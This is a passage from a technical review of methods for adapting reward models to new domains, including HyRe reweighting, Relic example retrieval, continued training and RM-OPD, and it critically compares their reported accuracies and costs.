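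Lee and colleagues chose separate ensemble weights for each dataset in RewardBench. A reward model with 2 billion parameters had 88.4% accuracy, and the equally weighted ensemble built from it scored 87.1%. Choosing the weights with one labeled example per dataset gave 86.5%, five gave 88.5% and ten gave 89.7%. Five examples therefore left this model only 0.1 points above its original accuracy, though the researchers emphasize the gains from one to five examples. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 94.0% to 94.7% with five examples and 95.0% with ten. The original models had no examples from the test datasets, so these comparisons aren't on equal data.

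Two other comparisons did give both methods the same number of labeled examples. In the first, with 40 examples, HyRe scored 87.7% and an earlier method of fitting the weights scored 84.5%. The second compared HyRe with Llama 3.1 8B, which received the examples in its prompt. On requests from Do Not Answer, ten examples raised Llama's accuracy from 46.6% to 63.4% and HyRe's from 58.6% to 71.3%. HyRe was more accurate both with and without the examples, but Llama improved more, by 16.8 points compared with 12.7.

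Reweighting can only use judgments that at least one head already makes. If a reward model can't process Bodo, for example, probably none of its heads can, and reweighting them wouldn't help. Reweighting also didn't improve on equal weights in four classification tasks where the inputs changed rather than people's preferences.

### Finding examples for the prompt

*Relic* (2025) tries to help reward models score answers in languages with little data, such as Bodo, by putting eight examples in the prompt before the new answer. The examples come from related languages with more data, such as Hindi or Bengali, and each contains a request and an answer marked good or bad. The reward model's weights don't change, so it doesn't get worse in the languages it already judges well.

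The difficult part is choosing the examples. *Relic* trains a retriever, a small model that searches a collection of texts, in three steps:

1. For a labeled answer in the target language, the retriever finds 25 good and 25 bad examples in a related language and combines them into 625 pairs.
2. The reward model scores the labeled answer once with each pair in its prompt. If the answer is good, the best pair is the one that gives it the highest score. If it is bad, the best pair gives it the lowest.
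3. Training teaches the retriever to rank that pair first.

The authors tested this with a Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and a translated safety dataset. EPR is an earlier retriever that learns to find relevant examples:

| Method | Bodo | Santali | Manipuri | Odia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No examples | 54.3 | 43.8 | 47.9 | 62.5 |
| EPR | 58.7 | 46.7 | 54.2 | 71.7 |
| *Relic* | 64.3 | 67.9 | 62.8 | 77.7 |

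EPR had no access to the related languages in this comparison. When given the same data as *Relic*, EPR averaged 64.1% and *Relic* 68.1%, so the new training method accounts for about 4 points of *Relic*'s average lead of 10. Without the related languages, the new method gained 6.5 points.

*Relic* puts only eight examples in the prompt, but it trains the retriever on 1,000 labeled answers in the target language and 5,000 in each related language. It doesn't need preference pairs, which saves some work because annotators only have to mark single answers as good or bad. All of these examples were machine-translated and manually reviewed, so the results may differ on text written by Bodo speakers.

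It also isn't clear that the examples help the reward model understand Bodo. The retriever picks separate examples for each of the two answers, so the reward model scores them under different prompts, and the prompt's own effect on the score no longer cancels out when the scores are compared. The retriever has also learned to find examples that raise the scores of good answers and lower those of bad ones. If the retriever can recognize a bad answer by itself, it can choose examples that lower the answer's score, even if the reward model can't tell that the answer is bad. Giving both answers the same examples would test this, as would training the retriever's underlying language model to label answers directly.

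### Continued training on the new domain

With thousands of preference pairs from the new domain, a developer can simply train the reward model further. Lee and colleagues did this with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, as a comparison for HyRe:

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 68.0 | 52.2 |
| Trained further on helpfulness | 73.0 | 32.6 |
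| Trained further on harmlessness | 32.1 | 73.3 |
| Ensemble with equal weights | 66.3 | 50.9 |
| Ensemble reweighted for helpfulness | 68.4 | 51.2 |
| Ensemble reweighted for harmlessness | 64.2 | 57.7 |

Further training on harmlessness raised accuracy on harmlessness by 21 points and lowered it on helpfulness by 36. Reweighting produced a much smaller gain and a much smaller loss. The researchers say reweighting for one criterion maintained or slightly improved accuracy on the other, but reweighting for harmlessness lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points compared with equal weights and by almost 4 compared with the original model. The fine-tuned models learned from full training sets and HyRe from a few examples, so the table compares their trade-offs but not how well they use the same data.

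These two criteria conflict unusually strongly, so this is close to a worst case. CodeScaler, a general reward model further trained on code, even improved slightly on chat. Still, a developer who continues training on one domain should retest the old ones, because lost accuracy there doesn't show up in the new domain's results.

### Interference in joint training

One way to prevent such losses is to keep pairs from the old domains in the training data. Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data largely worked for Bai and colleagues, and *VersaPRM* used data from many subjects to make a mathematics reward model more general. But all domains then share one set of weights, so an update that improves performance in one domain can reduce it in another.

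Suppose that training gives mathematics and safety equal weight. Let g be the gradient of each domain's loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. One step of size η changes the loss on mathematics by approximately

−(η / 2) · (‖g_math‖² + ⟨g_math, g_safety⟩).

With g_math = (2, 0) and g_safety = (−3, 1), the squared length of g_math is 4 and the inner product is −6, so the loss on mathematics rises by η. The loss on safety changes by −(η / 2) · (10 − 6) = −2η. The combined loss falls, so training continues in this direction even though the model gets worse at mathematics.

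Su and colleagues studied this problem in generative reward models with 7 billion parameters. Their training data had about 25,000 preference pairs each for mathematics, code and safety. They trained three specialists and several joint models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the right verdict. These are the average accuracies on four test sets per domain:

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
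| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.7 | 62.9 | 59.9 |
| Separate specialists | 86.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Joint method, mathematics only | 83.9 | 68.6 | 56.3 |
| Joint method, mathematics and code | 84.7 | 70.5 | 55.7 |
| Joint method, all three | 81.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| RM-OPD, all three | 86.0 | 73.9 | 78.6 |

Adding safety lowered the joint model's accuracy on mathematics by 3 points, which fits the explanation that gradients from different domains conflict. But interference can't explain the whole 5-point gap between the joint model and the mathematics specialist, because the joint method was already 3 points behind when trained on mathematics alone. Joint training can also help, as it did for Paul and colleagues' code reward models.

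RM-OPD, Su and colleagues' own method, first trains the specialists and then teaches a single student model to judge like them. The student writes a judgment, and the specialist for that domain assigns a probability to each token the student wrote. The training signal is the logarithm of the ratio of the specialist's probability to the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gave it 0.6, the signal is about 1.1, and the token becomes more likely in that context. If the specialist gave it 0.05, the signal is about −1.4, and the token becomes less likely. The student thus gets feedback on every step of its reasoning, while the joint method rewards or penalizes the whole judgment according to the verdict.

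Judgments about mathematics are long, so they made up 63% of the student's tokens, compared with 15% for safety. Su and colleagues therefore reweight the signals so that each domain counts equally. Without this step, accuracy was 3.4 points lower on code, 2.5 points lower on safety, and almost the same on mathematics.

RM-OPD and the joint method started from the same base model and used the same preference pairs, which makes this a fairer comparison than most. But RM-OPD requires training three specialists before the student's training can start. The specialists' input also included written criteria for each domain when they scored the student's judgments, while the joint model's input did not. These criteria added 1.7 points to RM-OPD's average, so they may account for about half of its 3.3-point average lead over the joint method in the table.

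The three domains don't include ordinary chat, so chat scores can show whether training on them hurts performance elsewhere. On RM-Bench's chat pairs, the untrained model scored 59.4%, the joint model 58.1% and RM-OPD 61.0%, so neither method changed performance much. One weakness of RM-OPD is that it assigns each request to exactly one specialist. A request for a program that steals passwords might go to the code specialist, which would teach the student to check whether the program works.

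### Cost, evidence and risk

| Method | Needed from the new domain | Main additional cost | Equal data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging | A fine-tuned model and a few labeled pairs | Trying values of λ | No, the merged model also benefits from its partner's training |
| Attribute scores | Nothing | Rating answers in the old domain | Same answers but more labels out of distribution, more of both on RewardBench |
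| HyRe | Five to ten labeled pairs | Under 1% more computation | Yes against prompting and another weighting method, no against fine-tuning |
| *Relic* | 1,000 labeled answers | Training retrievers, longer prompts | Yes for the 4-point gain over EPR, no for the 10-point gain |
| Continued training | A full preference dataset | A training run | No |
| RM-OPD | About 25,000 pairs per domain | A specialist for each domain | Same pairs, but extra criteria and computation |

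Merging and HyRe take little enough effort to try first, and a developer who doesn't like the result can go back to the original reward model. Their gains outside RewardBench were modest, though. HyRe, for example, raised the win rate of selected summaries from 61.4% with equal weights to 63.5% with 16 examples. Continued training can improve or damage a reward model much more. If the old domains still matter, joint training is the safer choice, and RM-OPD is worth the effort mainly when joint training clearly performs worse than the specialists.

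Choosing between these methods would be easier if a test gave each of them, including plain fine-tuning with some old data mixed in, the same 1,000 labeled examples. The test would also have to measure score levels, because these experiments mostly measured rankings. Merging, reweighting and new examples in the prompt can all raise or lower a reward model's scores across a whole domain, so a developer who filters answers by a score threshold needs to set the threshold again after adapting the model. Preference pairs aren't enough to set it, so someone has to judge whether individual answers from the new domain are good enough.
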